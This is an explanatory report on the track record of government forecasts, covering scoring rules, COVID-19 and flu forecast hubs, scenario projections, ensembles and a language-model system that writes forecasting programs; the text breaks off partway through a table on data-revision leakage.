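# How Well Government Forecasts Have Performed: Epidemics, Welfare, Reoffending and Fraud

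## What does it mean for a government forecast to have a good track record?

Government agencies forecast because they must commit money and staff before they know how much they will need. Health departments estimate how many people will be hospitalised with influenza, budget offices estimate what benefits will cost next year, probation services estimate who will offend again, and welfare agencies estimate which claims are fraudulent. Their methods range from a one-line rule to machine learning. Some agencies later compare their predictions with what happened. UK law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official economic and fiscal forecasts, to do this at least once a year, and its latest evaluation is the *Forecast evaluation report* (2026).

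These forecasts either predict a total for a whole population, such as hospital admissions or spending on a benefit, or give one person a score, usually the probability that he or she will reoffend or has made a false claim. A hospital manager setting the nursing rota for the next three weeks uses a forecast total to judge how many beds flu patients will fill. A probation manager uses a score to decide how closely to supervise someone who has just left prison. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revalidation*, the Ministry of Justice's check of its own tools, that such scores help set the intensity of supervision in England and Wales.

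### What a record has to contain

When many people forecast an epidemic, some are likely to be right by chance. A good track record therefore has to start with forecasts that nobody can change once the outcome is known. Even an honest modeller who already has the winter's hospital admissions can adjust a model until it fits them. A prospective test prevents this because forecasters submit their numbers before the outcome occurs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs its flu forecasting exercise this way, with teams submitting forecasts every week for admissions up to three weeks ahead, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

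The forecast also needs an outcome that everyone counts in the same way. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec, a risk tool built on Swedish data, on 1,770 people leaving English prisons. In the Swedish data 21% had reoffended violently within two years, compared with 43% in the English data. Most of that gap probably comes from how reoffending was counted, since official reoffending statistics for the two countries are similar. The Swedish researchers counted convictions, while the English test also counted people whom the police only suspected. The Ministry of Justice uses another, narrower measure, "proven" reoffending, which leaves out every crime that the police never detect.

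A track record also depends on the baseline, a deliberately simple forecast that a useful model must beat. CDC's baseline for flu uses last week's admissions as the central estimate and adds a range of uncertainty around it. This is easy to beat in a quiet month but surprisingly hard to beat when admissions fluctuate. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasts that draw on wastewater signals, instead uses ARIMA, a standard statistical model for data over time. A model that beats a "no change" forecast may still lose to ARIMA, so "better than the baseline" means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

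### Forecasts and scenarios

Much of what governments publish about the future is not a prediction, so it cannot fail as one. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen. A scenario projection is conditional, describing what would happen if X were true. It usually gives the probability of various outcomes under X but not the probability of X itself.

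CDC's planning for COVID-19 in the winter of 2025–26 shows the difference. CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* describes two "what-if" cases, one in which no variant with significant power to evade immunity emerges, and one in which a moderately evasive variant arrives in November. If no such variant had arrived, the second projection would not have been wrong, because its condition was not met. The first projection also depended on other assumptions, including that vaccination among people over 65 would match the previous year's rate. To test a scenario fairly, an evaluator first has to check whether its conditions held.

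The line between forecasts and scenarios is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Runge and colleagues point out that a set of scenarios can become a forecast if it spans the important uncertainties and each scenario has a probability attached. Budget forecasts, in turn, resemble scenarios because they depend on assumptions. OBR's central forecast assumes that stated government policy continues and no shocks arrive, though OBR admits that policy changes "are the rule rather than the exception". When a forecast misses, OBR tries to separate shocks from differences that better models or data could have anticipated, and both from mistakes that its staff would have corrected had they spotted them.

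American customs duties show how much such sorting matters. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for Congress, assumes that current law and the administration of taxes will stay broadly as they are. In January 2025 it projected 76 billion dollars of customs revenue for the fiscal year. The government collected 195 billion, because the new administration raised tariffs. CBO (2026) reports that its January projection of total revenue was off by 203 billion dollars, or 4%, with customs duties included, and by 89 billion, or 2%, without them. By convention, CBO removes the estimated effects of later legislation from its error figures but leaves in the effects of administrative decisions, because these are hard to isolate. The 2% figure is a fairer measure of the modellers' work, though a treasury official planning borrowing would care about the 4%.

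### Scoring a forecast of a total

A careful forecaster gives a central estimate (the median) and one or more prediction intervals around it, because nobody can be expected to predict the exact number of admissions three weeks ahead. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time, and coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside it. If a team's 95% intervals contained the true figure in 70 of 100 cases, its coverage was 70%, and the team was far too confident.

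A forecaster can get perfect coverage by making the intervals uselessly wide, for example by always predicting between zero and a million admissions. The model with coverage closest to the stated level also doesn't always forecast best. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares two models from the 2016–17 flu season whose intervals were about equally wide. One model's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and the other's covered all of them, but the second model scored better overall because the first was penalised for the outcomes it missed.

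The score that Bracher and colleagues set out, the weighted interval score or WIS, charges a forecaster both for wide intervals and for misses. *EpiFlow* calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. It starts from a score for a single interval. Let *l* and *u* be the interval's lower and upper ends, *y* the outcome, and α the share of outcomes that should fall outside (0.05 for a 95% interval). Then

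$$IS_{\alpha} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

where the symbol **1**(…) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The forecaster pays the width of the interval whatever happens, and pays again, in proportion to the distance, if the outcome lands outside. The penalty is steeper for a 95% interval (40 times the distance) than for a 50% interval (4 times), because a forecaster who claims 95% confidence has less excuse for missing. The WIS combines *K* such intervals with the distance between the outcome and the median *m*:

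$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. The score is in the same units as the outcome, so a WIS for admissions is a number of patients. If a forecast gives only a median, the WIS is the absolute difference between that median and the outcome.

Suppose a region had 150 flu admissions last week. A model predicts a fall, with a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 50 to 170. The baseline predicts no change, with a median of 150, a 50% interval of 130 to 170 and a 95% interval of 90 to 210. Admissions rise to 190.

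| Part of the score | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Median: half the distance to 190 | 90 ÷ 2 = 45 | 40 ÷ 2 = 20 |
| 50% interval: a quarter of width plus penalty | (40 + 4 × 70) ÷ 4 = 80 | (40 + 4 × 20) ÷ 4 = 30 |
| 95% interval: a fortieth of width plus penalty | (120 + 40 × 20) ÷ 40 = 23 | 120 ÷ 40 = 3 |
| Sum | 148 | 53 |
| WIS (sum ÷ 2.5) | 59.2 | 21.2 |

Relative WIS is the model's score divided by the baseline's, here 59.2 ÷ 21.2, or about 2.8. Any value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline. The two forecasts had equally wide intervals, so the whole difference in score comes from the intervals' positions.

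A track record covers more than one week, and the way the weekly scores are averaged can change the verdict. Suppose that the following week both forecasters repeat their numbers and admissions drop to 105. The model scores 6.2 and the baseline 24.2. Over the two weeks, the model's plain average is 32.7 against the baseline's 22.7, a relative WIS of 1.44, which makes the model look poor. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, gives 19.2 against 22.7, a relative WIS of 0.85, which makes it look good. The results differ because the plain average penalises one large miss much more heavily. Bracher and colleagues recommend the sum or the plain average because these keep the score "proper", meaning that forecasters gain nothing by reporting anything other than what they believe. CDC uses geometric means and computes them on the logarithms of the counts, so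 that big states do not dominate small ones and teams that skipped some states can still be compared. *EpiFlow* uses a third method, in which a model's relative WIS summarises its score ratios against all the models in the field, so two publications can both report "relative WIS" but calculate it differently.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is again 190. The WIS favours the forecast centred on 80, by 88.9 to 105.3 (values from the 2022 *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues). The logarithmic score, an older measure based only on the probability a forecaster gave to the exact outcome, favours the wider forecast centred on 60. The WIS ranking makes more sense for a hospital, because a planner who prepared for the pessimistic end of the narrower forecast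 would have had 128 beds ready, against 118 for the other. Bracher and colleagues think the logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

### Scoring a forecast about a person

Scores for individuals need different measures, because each person either has the outcome or does not. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the rates that follow. For example, about 10% of the people a tool gives a 10% risk of reoffending should go on to reoffend. Discrimination, which here has nothing to do with unequal treatment, is how well the tool ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

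An agency that acts on scores generally picks a cut-off and flags everyone above it. The AUC is then not much help, because it averages over every possible cut-off, most of which no agency would use. Beaudry and colleagues complain that many studies of risk tools report only the AUC. The hit rate and the false positive rate are what matter for the people concerned. The hit rate is the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the outcome, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway. Both depend on the cut-off, and the hit rate also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the population.

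Suppose a welfare agency scores 10,000 claimants, 7% of whom have made a false claim. Its tool flags 70% of those who made a false claim and wrongly flags 25% of the rest.

| | False claim | Honest claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 490 | 2,325 | 2,815 |
| Not flagged | 210 | 6,975 | 7,185 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is 490 out of 2,815, or about 17%. That beats picking claimants at random, which would give 7%, but investigators would still open nearly five honest files for every false one. If the base rate were 1%, the same tool's hit rate would fall below 3%. The hit rate rises when the outcome is common. At a cut-off of 30%, OxRec wrongly flagged 41% of the released prisoners who did not reoffend within a year, a much higher false positive rate than in the example, but its hit rate was 45% because 31% of the whole group reoffended. How many wrong flags an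 agency should accept depends on what happens to the people flagged. Beaudry and colleagues can accept a high rate of wrong flags if the consequence is extra support on release, which is very different from a letter that suspends someone's benefits.

A tool can rank people well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Suppose it gives 1,000 offenders a 2% risk of reoffending and another 1,000 a 10% risk, and the actual rates turn out to be 6% and 30%. Its AUC is 0.70, the same as if it had given the correct rates, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The error would not matter to an agency that only wanted to know whom to see first. But an agency that reserved intensive supervision for anyone above 20% would give it to nobody, and one that added up the scores to plan its caseload would expect 120 reoffenders and get 360. A tool can also be perfectly calibrated overall but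 unable to distinguish between people, as it would be if it gave every claimant in the welfare example a 7% risk.

Some real tools rank people well but underestimate their risk. OxRec's AUC in England was 0.71, but before the researchers adjusted the tool, the actual risk was two to three times what it predicted. "A poorly calibrated model can still discriminate well," Craik and colleagues write. One of their own tools, which predicts offences involving indecent images of children, was excellent at ranking men by risk (0.857 on a measure closely related to the AUC), but it predicted a reoffending rate of about 0.84% when the actual rate was 1.50%.

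### Outcomes that nobody sees

Every measure so far assumes that the evaluator can find out what happened to each person, but the agency's own decision often prevents this. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty. Outcomes are recorded only for the cases that officials chose to release or act on, and those cases are not a random sample.

In bail cases, a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes judges' earlier decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) uses the parallel case of loans to explain that this affects only some disagreements between a tool and a human. The record can show who was right when the tool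 is stricter than the human, but not when it is more lenient.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants. A tool would also release 700, but only 600 of them are the same people, and 90 of those 600 fail to appear. The judges jailed the other 100, so anywhere from none to all of them might have failed to appear if released. The tool's failure rate is therefore between 13% and 27%, and the existing data can't narrow that range without further assumptions. D'Amour's article is a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that a trial which randomly gives some officials the tool's advice can tighten such bounds, and can measure exactly how much the advice changes the officials' own accuracy.

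Agencies learn which claims are fraudulent by investigating them. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, describes insurers who always investigate the claims with the highest scores and never the lowest. A welfare agency that did so with the 10,000 claimants above would learn about the 490 false claims and 2,325 honest ones among its flags, but not about the 210 false claims it missed. It could therefore report the 17% hit rate but not the 70% catch rate. If it then retrained the tool on its own investigations, the tool would keep missing any new type of fraud that scored low. Checking a random sample of unflagged claimants would address both problems, but it would find less fraud per investigation. In the example, 1,000 such checks would find about 29 false claims, compared with about 174 from 1,000 investigations of flagged claimants.

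## How accurate were the epidemic forecasts that health agencies used?

Epidemic forecasting has an unusually complete record because health agencies find out within weeks how many people died or went into hospital, whatever they had forecast. A welfare agency, by contrast, never learns about the false claims it did not investigate. Much of the epidemic record comes from forecast hubs, in which many independent teams predict the same numbers for the same dates and a central group collects, combines and scores their predictions.

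### How a forecast hub works

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub started in April 2020 as a partnership between CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and CDC now coordinates it. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, teams submit forecasts each week of hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. Some teams use statistical models that extend past patterns, and others simulate how the virus spreads from person to person.

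Every team submits at least 23 quantiles for each number it forecasts. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below a stated share of the time, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles form a 95% prediction interval. The hub checks that each file covers the right dates and contains the required values. It then combines the teams' forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble, by taking the median of their values at each quantile. If five teams' central estimates for a state are 80, 95, 100, 130 and 400 admissions, the ensemble's central estimate is 100. The average would be 161 because of the one extreme forecast.

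The hub also produces a no-change baseline like the one CDC uses for flu. Forecasts are made each week before the real counts are known, and the hub later scores every forecast against those counts, mainly by weighted interval score (WIS).

Other hubs now run on shared software, described in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (2025). The paper cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would help them in the next health emergency.

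### COVID-19 deaths

The hub's forecasts of deaths were its most successful. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored 27 individual models and the ensemble on 79 weeks of forecasts, from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen of the 28 beat the baseline at one to four weeks ahead. The ensemble came first with a relative WIS of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, whereas those of three individual models contained only about a third.

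The ensemble produced the best forecast for a given place and week less often than any other model. But it ranked in the top half of models more than 75% of the time, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. That consistency is useful to an agency that has to choose one forecast in advance.

Accuracy fell quickly the further ahead teams forecast. Across all the teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Yet 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks, compared with only 11 at one week. Last week's count is a good guide to next week's deaths, so a model has little to add, but it is a poor guide to deaths a month away. In the paper's summary, the error at 20 weeks is three to five times the one-week error. In the detailed results it is 2.9 to 4 times, based on the only two teams that forecast that far ahead for all 50 states.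 The largest part of the extra error came from underestimating how far deaths could rise.

Averages over 79 weeks also don't show how accurate the forecasts were in the weeks that mattered most. Cramer and colleagues examined four waves separately and found that models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In North Dakota's wave of late 2020 and Florida's of summer 2021, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because the intervals were very wide. The ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts were worst for early December 2020, near the start of the deadliest winter, and 15 of the 26 other models did better for that period.

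### COVID-19 cases, and why CDC stopped publishing the forecasts

The CDC first posted forecasts of COVID-19 cases in August 2020. People test positive before they go into hospital or die, so a good case forecast would give officials more warning than a death forecast. Cases are also harder to predict, because forecasters can use recent cases to predict deaths but have no equally reliable earlier signal for cases.

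Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Some 97% of these were for individual counties, so the large total is a poor guide to how many separate waves the teams faced. By the paper's own counts, only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states and 11 of 22 for the country as a whole, although its summary says that most forecasts beat it.

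The teams were badly overconfident. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. The 95% intervals contained fewer than half of outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The ensemble often predicted that cases would rise in these waves, but much more slowly than they did. During rapid rises and falls, the baseline, which always predicts a flat trend, beat most teams only because its intervals were wider.

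As the forecasts came in, CDC checked how often the outcomes fell within the prediction intervals. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the outcomes across the states and territories fell within the ensemble's 95% intervals, even for forecasts made one week ahead. This share dropped again in the surges that followed, and in December 2021 CDC stopped posting case forecasts. The last set it posted, as Omicron spread, had the worst scores of the period. In most places, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

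CDC withdrew the case forecasts because their stated uncertainty had repeatedly proved wrong. But it took 13 months to do so after the first clear failure, and it kept publishing them through the peak of one deadly winter and the whole Delta wave. The hub continued without them and now concentrates on hospital admissions, which hospitals report widely and can prepare for by adding staff or delaying operations. Since June 2025 it has also accepted forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19.

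One team's model, LNQ-ens1, did much better on cases. It combined three machine-learning models, and the team adjusted their weights by hand each week. Its coverage stayed close to the stated level in every phase it forecast. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before Delta, so nobody knows whether the model would have done as well in the two hardest waves. Lopez and colleagues could not tell which part of the method explained its better performance, because hub teams describe their models only briefly.

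### Influenza in the United States and Europe

Official flu counts arrive a week or more late, so in 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends to estimate current flu activity from web searches. Its estimates matched past seasons well but missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. From August 2011 they were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than twice the CDC's figure for doctor visits. Using the CDC's data from three weeks earlier as the current estimate would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

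CDC began its own flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, in 2013. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons and found that the ensemble of teams' forecasts was among the best every year. No type of model was consistently the most accurate. Statistical models generally did better while teams were forecasting doctor visits for flu-like illness, up to 2020, but not after FluSight switched to hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, although the link was statistically significant in only four seasons. They may have learned from experience, or weaker teams may have dropped out.

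CDC found that, in the 2023–24 season, the ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models evaluated, all except UMass-flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. But the ensemble's 50% interval missed both the rise in admissions in November and the fall in January. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so two random misses would prove little, but these came when the trend changed. Coverage across the models was also lowest for 30 December, when admissions peaked.

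Flu was much harder to forecast the next season. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) reports that weekly flu admissions passed 50,000 in February 2025, after peaking below 30,000 in each of the two previous seasons. The scores come from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University that also competes in the hubs. For flu, the ensemble's average WIS was 140.8, about 9% worse than the best single model's 128.6. For COVID-19 admissions that winter, the ensemble ranked first with 35.2, and the next-best model scored 37.8. Most flu models' 95% intervals were too narrow.

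Results were similar in Europe, where the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched a hub, RespiCast, in 2023 to forecast doctor visits for respiratory illness in 26 countries. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), the ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks over two winters. Its prediction intervals were somewhat too narrow, and its advantage shrank in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, the data were noisier or reports arrived late.

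### Why forecasts fail when the trend turns

In Delphi's comparison, forecast errors were about twice as large at the 2024–25 flu peak as before or after it. This is partly because errors counted in patients grow when there are more patients, but the forecasts were also wrong in consistent ways.

Models trained on past winters, including Delphi's own and the best from other teams, predicted the downturn far too early because this season rose higher and lasted longer than earlier ones. Redman and Mullany's model instead extended the recent trend. During the first five weeks it correctly predicted continued growth and beat both the baseline and Delphi's model, but it kept predicting growth after admissions levelled off. Over the whole season, its national error was 21% higher than the baseline's.

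Afterwards, Redman and Mullany capped the model's predictions at the highest level of the previous two seasons, which brought its error below the baseline's. They acknowledge that this fix is flawed because the real peak was far above the cap. In an even more severe season, a capped model would fail to predict the surge that hospitals needed to know about.

Forecasters also work from data that hospitals keep correcting for weeks. When Delphi reran one of its models with the corrected figures, which nobody had at the time, the model's score improved by about 20%. The improvement was especially large during the epidemic's rise and peak.

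A forecaster can allow for turning points by widening the range, but a wide range is less useful. As flu admissions climbed, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) forecast that there would likely be between 5,400 and 26,800 in the week ending 27 December, a range whose top is about five times its bottom. ContagionLive (2026), a medical news site, reported that weekly admissions then nearly doubled in one week, from 9,944. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) said that the forecasts had become less accurate as admissions rose, and predicted a stable or uncertain national trend. But admissions fell from nearly 40,000 to about 27,400 in the week ending 10 January, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions dip* (2026).

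Cramer and colleagues explain why judging forecasters mainly on turning points could backfire, even though forecasts matter most then. Sharp turns are rare, and an evaluator who looks only at the weeks when one happened will reward models that constantly predict sharp turns. A fair test also has to count false alarms, when a model predicted a turn that never came.

### Looking months ahead

Vaccine policy and winter planning need projections that look further than four weeks ahead. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, published projections for 12 to 52 weeks, often about six months. Each projection depended on stated assumptions. In nearly every round, organisers picked two uncertainties and two levels for each, which gave four scenarios. One uncertainty might be how easily a new variant spreads and the other whether regulators approve vaccines for children. Between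 four and nine teams modelled each scenario, and the hub combined their results.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, evaluated the 14 rounds that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. For 14 of the 19 assumptions that they could compare with data, such as vaccination rates, the scenarios bracketed the real value for most of the period.

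New variants made the scenarios wrong. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the organisers had not anticipated took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Each scenario fixed how easily the virus spread and how well it evaded immunity, so a variant with different properties made all four wrong. The gap of about five weeks between choosing the assumptions and publishing the results made this worse. The hub cancelled its tenth round because Omicron arrived before release. In its last four rounds, it made the arrival of an immune-evading variant one of the two uncertainties the scenarios covered, and those scenarios stayed plausible.

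Howerton and colleagues then tested how well the models performed when their assumptions held. They dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant and kept only the scenarios closest to what happened, which left about 31% of the original scenario-weeks. On these, the ensemble had 46% less error than a no-change baseline for cases, 39% less for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths, but its 95% intervals contained only about 79% of outcomes. This was a generous test because the evaluators chose the scenarios after they knew the outcomes, while a planner in 2021 could not have known which scenario would be closest or that a new variant would make all four obsolete.

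CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares the outlook the agency published in August 2024 with what happened that winter. CDC says it did not intend the outlook as a forecast, but it did attach probabilities to some outcomes. Its experts gave a 54% chance that the combined peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV (a common respiratory virus) would be within 20% of the previous winter's. The peak was within that range, at 19.3 per 100,000 people compared with 21 the previous winter.

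The forecast total was right even though the forecast for flu, its largest part, was wrong. Experts had expected a flu peak similar to or lower than the previous year's, but the season was the first high-severity one for flu since 2017–18. COVID-19 and RSV both peaked lower than the year before.

For COVID-19, CDC's August outlook gave two scenarios, with peaks of 7.2 to 9.7 and 4.2 to 5.8 admissions per 100,000. The actual peak was 4.2, which CDC counts as agreement with the lower scenario. But the outlook assumed that a variant with a strong ability to evade immunity would emerge by November, and none did, so the match provides little evidence about the model's quality. In December, CDC added a scenario without such a variant, projecting a small winter wave or none, and the winter wave was indeed smaller than the previous summer's.

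CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the combined peak the following winter was again within 20% of the previous one, but COVID-19 peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 when CDC had expected about 4.2 or more. CDC, which was evaluating its own outlook, also describes RSV's peak as consistent with its forecast of a similar season, which it defines as within 20%. The figures it reports show a slightly larger drop of 23%, from 3.9 to 3.0.

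### How much does combining models add?

The record so far supports ensembles, but their advantage over the best single model can be small. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, point out that the COVID-19 ensemble for deaths was only 1% more accurate than the best single model, despite contributions from dozens of teams. That figure compares the errors of the central estimates, which were 0.66 of the baseline's for the ensemble and 0.67 for the best single model. On the relative weighted interval score (WIS), which also scores the forecast ranges, the ensemble's lead was about 3% (0.61 against 0.63).

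In later seasons the ensemble sometimes lost to individual models.

| Forecasts | The ensemble's place | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | First | Cramer and colleagues |
| COVID-19 cases, 2020–21 | Second on most measures, behind LNQ-ens1 | Lopez and colleagues |
| Flu admissions, 2021–22 | Second | Dudley and Eisenberg |
| Flu admissions, 2022–23 | Fifth of 17 | Dudley and Eisenberg |
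| Flu admissions, 2023–24 | Behind one model, ahead of 27 | CDC |
| Flu admissions, 2024–25 | Behind at least two models | Delphi |
| COVID-19 admissions, 2024–25 | First | Delphi |

Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the small gains to errors the models share. Combining models helps by cancelling errors that differ, but most teams use similar methods and the same official data. Among the COVID-19 case models that Dudley and Eisenberg compared, the average correlation between errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into four groups, the correlation within groups was 0.91, so the hub's many models produced only a few distinct kinds of forecast.

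However, their estimate of what the hub lost through this is too high. They divide 0.95 by 28 to calculate that 28 weak but independent models, each with 95% of the baseline's error, would combine into a forecast with only 3% of it. Averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28, but their typical size only by the square root of 28, about 5.3. The combined forecast would have about 18% of the baseline's error, still far less than the real ensemble's 66%.

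The standard formula for averaging shows how much correlation matters. If *N* models are unbiased, each has a typical error *e* and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of

$$e\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

The middle-ranked model for deaths had 87% of the baseline's error. For 28 such models with a correlation of 0.60, the formula gives a combined forecast with 68% of the baseline's error, close to the actual 66%. The comparison is rough because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the hub takes medians instead of averages. Adding more models of the same kind helps little because, by the same formula, ten models would give 70% and an unlimited number would give 67%.

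Comparing the ensemble with the best single model also doesn't help agencies choose, because nobody knows in advance which model will perform best. UMass-MechBayes was the best single model for COVID-19 deaths, LNQ-ens1 for cases until it withdrew, UMass-flusion for flu in 2023–24 and PSI-PROF for flu in 2024–25. A health department choosing one model in the autumn would be better off comparing the ensemble with a typical model. For deaths, the ensemble had 24% less error than a typical model.

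Combining forecasts also partly corrects individual teams' overconfidence. In the Scenario Modeling Hub, the median team's 95% intervals contained about 40% of outcomes, compared with 79% for the ensemble. That hub mixes the teams' probability distributions after trimming the extremes, so the ensemble's intervals widen when teams disagree. Howerton and colleagues found that this worked better than taking the median at each quantile, as the Forecast Hub does.

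Combining forecasts cannot correct an error that nearly every team makes in the same direction, as happened when cases and deaths surged. Giving more weight to teams with good past scores did not solve this during the pandemic. Lopez and colleagues found that a weighted ensemble of case forecasts did no better than the simple median, probably because there was little history for setting the weights. Dudley and Eisenberg propose that hubs reward models for the new information they add to the ensemble, even if those models are less accurate on their own, but they have not yet tested this in a live season.

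## Do AI-built forecasts still beat official ones when tested in real time?

Since 2025 the most prominent challenger to the official ensembles has been a Google system in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes the forecasting programs. In Google's first test, on a past winter, the system beat CDC's COVID-19 ensemble by 11%. Most of that lead probably came from corrected data that forecasters didn't have that winter. A revised version forecast the next winter in real time and did at least as well as the official ensembles.

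### How the system writes its programs

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which can work on any problem where a computer can score the answer. The researchers give a language model a description of the problem, the data and the scoring rule, which for epidemics is the weighted interval score (WIS). The model writes a program, and ERA runs and scores it. ERA then gives the model one of the existing programs with its score and prompts the model to improve it. The programs form a tree, with each new version branching off the one it was based on.

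Rewriting only the best program so far could lead to a dead end, so ERA also spends time on others. At each step it picks the program *u* with the highest value of

$$r_u + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V_u}$$

where *r* is higher the better the program ranks among all those written so far, *P* is one divided by the number of programs, *N* is the total number of visits to all programs and *V* is the number of visits to this one. A program gets one visit when ERA creates it and another each time ERA adds a descendant. The second term is therefore largest for programs that ERA has developed least, and the constant *c* sets how much weight this gets. Every program stays eligible, so ERA can return to an approach it had dropped. Scores generally stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

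Many of ERA's ideas came from human forecasters. The researchers gave it short public descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 hub, and its versions of six of them scored better than the originals. They also had a language model merge pairs of these methods into 26 hybrids, 11 of which scored better than both of the methods they combined. The best hybrids combined different kinds of model, such as one that estimates how fast the disease is spreading and one that extends recent trends.

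The researchers also used a flu forecasting task to test whether the tree search improves on the language model alone. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the search reached a WIS of 72.7, against 92.4 for generating many separate programs and keeping the best. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two methods scored almost the same, at 84.6 and 85.0. These scores come from the data the search was trying to fit, so they measure how well ERA searches but are weak evidence of how well its programs would forecast a new winter.

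### An 11% lead on a past winter

For the main COVID-19 test, Aygün and colleagues replayed the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA wrote programs, chose one based on its performance over the previous six weeks, and used it to forecast hospital admissions in 52 states and territories. Its mean WIS was 25.9, against 29.1 for the CDC ensemble, and it scored better in most states. The paper lists 14 other strategies that also beat the ensemble, but some may have done so by luck, because the researchers tried several dozen strategies and this comparison covered only three weekly forecast dates.

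The CDC ensemble made its forecasts live, while ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, after hospitals had corrected their winter figures. The paper acknowledges that its comparison ignores this difference. Testing a model with information that forecasters would not have had at the time is called leakage, and it can make an ordinary model look excellent. Suppose a state reports 60 admissions for last week, later raises the figure to 100 as late reports arrive, and has 105 admissions this week. A model that predicts no change would forecast 60 if run live, and miss by 45. If run months later on the corrected data, it would forecast 100 and miss by 5.

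Bracher and Funk (2026) measured the effect in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, using files that Google's team shared with them. They grouped 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest figure available at the time later changed, then compared the two forecasts within each group.

| Later change in the last available figure | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the CDC ensemble's |
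|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

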